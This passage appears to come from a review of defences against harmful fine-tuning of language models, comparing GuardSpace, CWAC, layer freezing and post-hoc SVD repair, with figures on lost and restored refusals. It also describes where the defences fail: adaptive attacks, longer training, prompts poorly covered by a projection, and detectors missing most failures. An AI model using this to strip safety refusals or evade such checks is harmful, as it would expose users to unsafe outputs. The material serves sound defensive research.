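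Freezing layers protected the same model much less well in Lee and colleagues' mixed-data test, where the model lost most of its refusals once 15 of 100 examples were harmful. The two studies used different training recipes and scoring, so they don't show which defence is stronger. GuardSpace could plausibly do better because a layer freeze still lets the upper layers learn any response to a harmful prompt, while the null-space restriction leaves the adapter hardly able to respond to such a prompt, so it learns little from harmful examples.

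That reasoning holds only for prompts whose activations resemble those of the calibration prompts. The harmfulness score was 24.8% when the projection was built from 120 prompts, and it fell to between about 4% and 6% with 220 or more. Using a different one of the three public prompt collections made little difference. The harmful training examples also came from an existing collection and weren't designed to get past the projection. An attacker could look for requests that the projection covers poorly, and these results don't show how hard that would be.

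### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues argue that a defence has to constrain both a layer's weights and its activations. Leaving aside the fixed function f, a layer with weights W₀ and input h₀ produces W₀h₀. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the output changes by

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀ + ΔWΔh

Peng and colleagues drop the last term, which is small when both changes are small. If a defence keeps ΔW near zero, a changed input can still make the first term large. If the defence instead keeps Δh near zero on a set of reference prompts, ΔW can still alter the output, particularly on prompts outside that set.

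The algebra shows only that constraining one side can fail, since a large change in the output might have no effect on refusals. Also, given the same text, a layer's input changes only if earlier layers have changed, so constraining every weight matrix would limit Δh as well. The argument therefore applies best to defences that restrict only part of the network, such as ActSVD's directions or a band of middle layers.

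Peng and colleagues' own method, CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints), restricts the weights much as GuardSpace does. It multiplies each update to the last matrix of an MLP by a projection onto input directions that harmful prompts barely use. To constrain the activations, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. During fine-tuning, they show the model extra harmful prompts and add a penalty to the loss when the features linked to refusals differ from their original values. This part of CWAC isn't a freeze, because the penalty discourages changes to those features but doesn't prevent them.

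Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the share of the model's responses to malicious prompts that were unsafe. It includes results for SPPFT, which freezes a band of layers.

| Harmful share of training data | No defence | SPPFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7% | 40.9% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 45.8% | 20.0% |
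| 20% | 74.9% | 57.6% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 64.9% | 30.8% |

CWAC did far better than the layer freeze at every share and kept accuracy on the reviews at about 94%, but its unsafe responses still roughly tripled between the first and last rows. Its harmfulness score also depended on the learning rate, rising from 35% to 68% over part of the range that Peng and colleagues tried.

Tested separately, each constraint did better than most of the rival defences on four models, and the combination did best throughout. This supports using both, but it also shows that either one alone can be fairly effective, which a reader might doubt from the algebra.

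GuardSpace reported a much lower score than CWAC on SST-2 with 10% harmful data, 1.2% against 20.0%. But Peng and colleagues' training was more destructive, since the undefended model reached 78.9% in their test and 48.0% in GuardSpace's. Neither team tested the other's method, so we can't tell from these figures whether the activation penalty adds anything to GuardSpace's restriction. CWAC also needs a well-trained sparse autoencoder for each model, which takes considerable computing power, and Peng and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

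### Removing directions after training

A defender can also wait until training is over and look for the damage in the update itself. Lee and colleagues, who ran the layer-freezing tests, tried this on four models. The defender subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get ΔW, takes its SVD and removes the two largest pieces:

W + ΔW − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

This method doesn't require calibration prompts or deciding in advance which directions produce refusals. It relies on the harmful part of the training being concentrated in the largest components of the update.

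Whenever a short attack that trained only the attention matrices had removed the refusals, the repair of taking out the top two directions of the update brought them back to between 76% and 100%. This held with anywhere from 5 to 100 harmful examples. Removing two random directions never brought refusals above 26%, but this comparison is limited because the top two directions make up much more of the update, and undoing a large part of any update should bring back some of the original behaviour.

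The repair on Llama-3.1-8B weakened under changes to the training that a customer could easily make for innocent reasons. It recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in the short attacks, but 74% when Lee and colleagues also trained the MLP matrices, and only 35% when they trained for eight passes instead of three.

The repair can also undo much of the improvement the customer wanted from fine-tuning. On mixed data, removing four directions restored refusals to at least 98% in all nine runs. Using the smallest number of directions that was enough in each run, Lee and colleagues found that the repaired models kept, on average, 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to the correct answers. But they kept only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how much the model's own answers overlap with the reference answers. A company that checked only the probabilities would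 miss this loss.

Lee and colleagues also could not reliably tell when the repair had failed. Their detector, which looks for unusual patterns in an update's singular values, flagged only 3 of 14 failures on Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the eleven missed failures came from ordinary fine-tuning runs. An adaptive attack on the same model defeated the repair completely.
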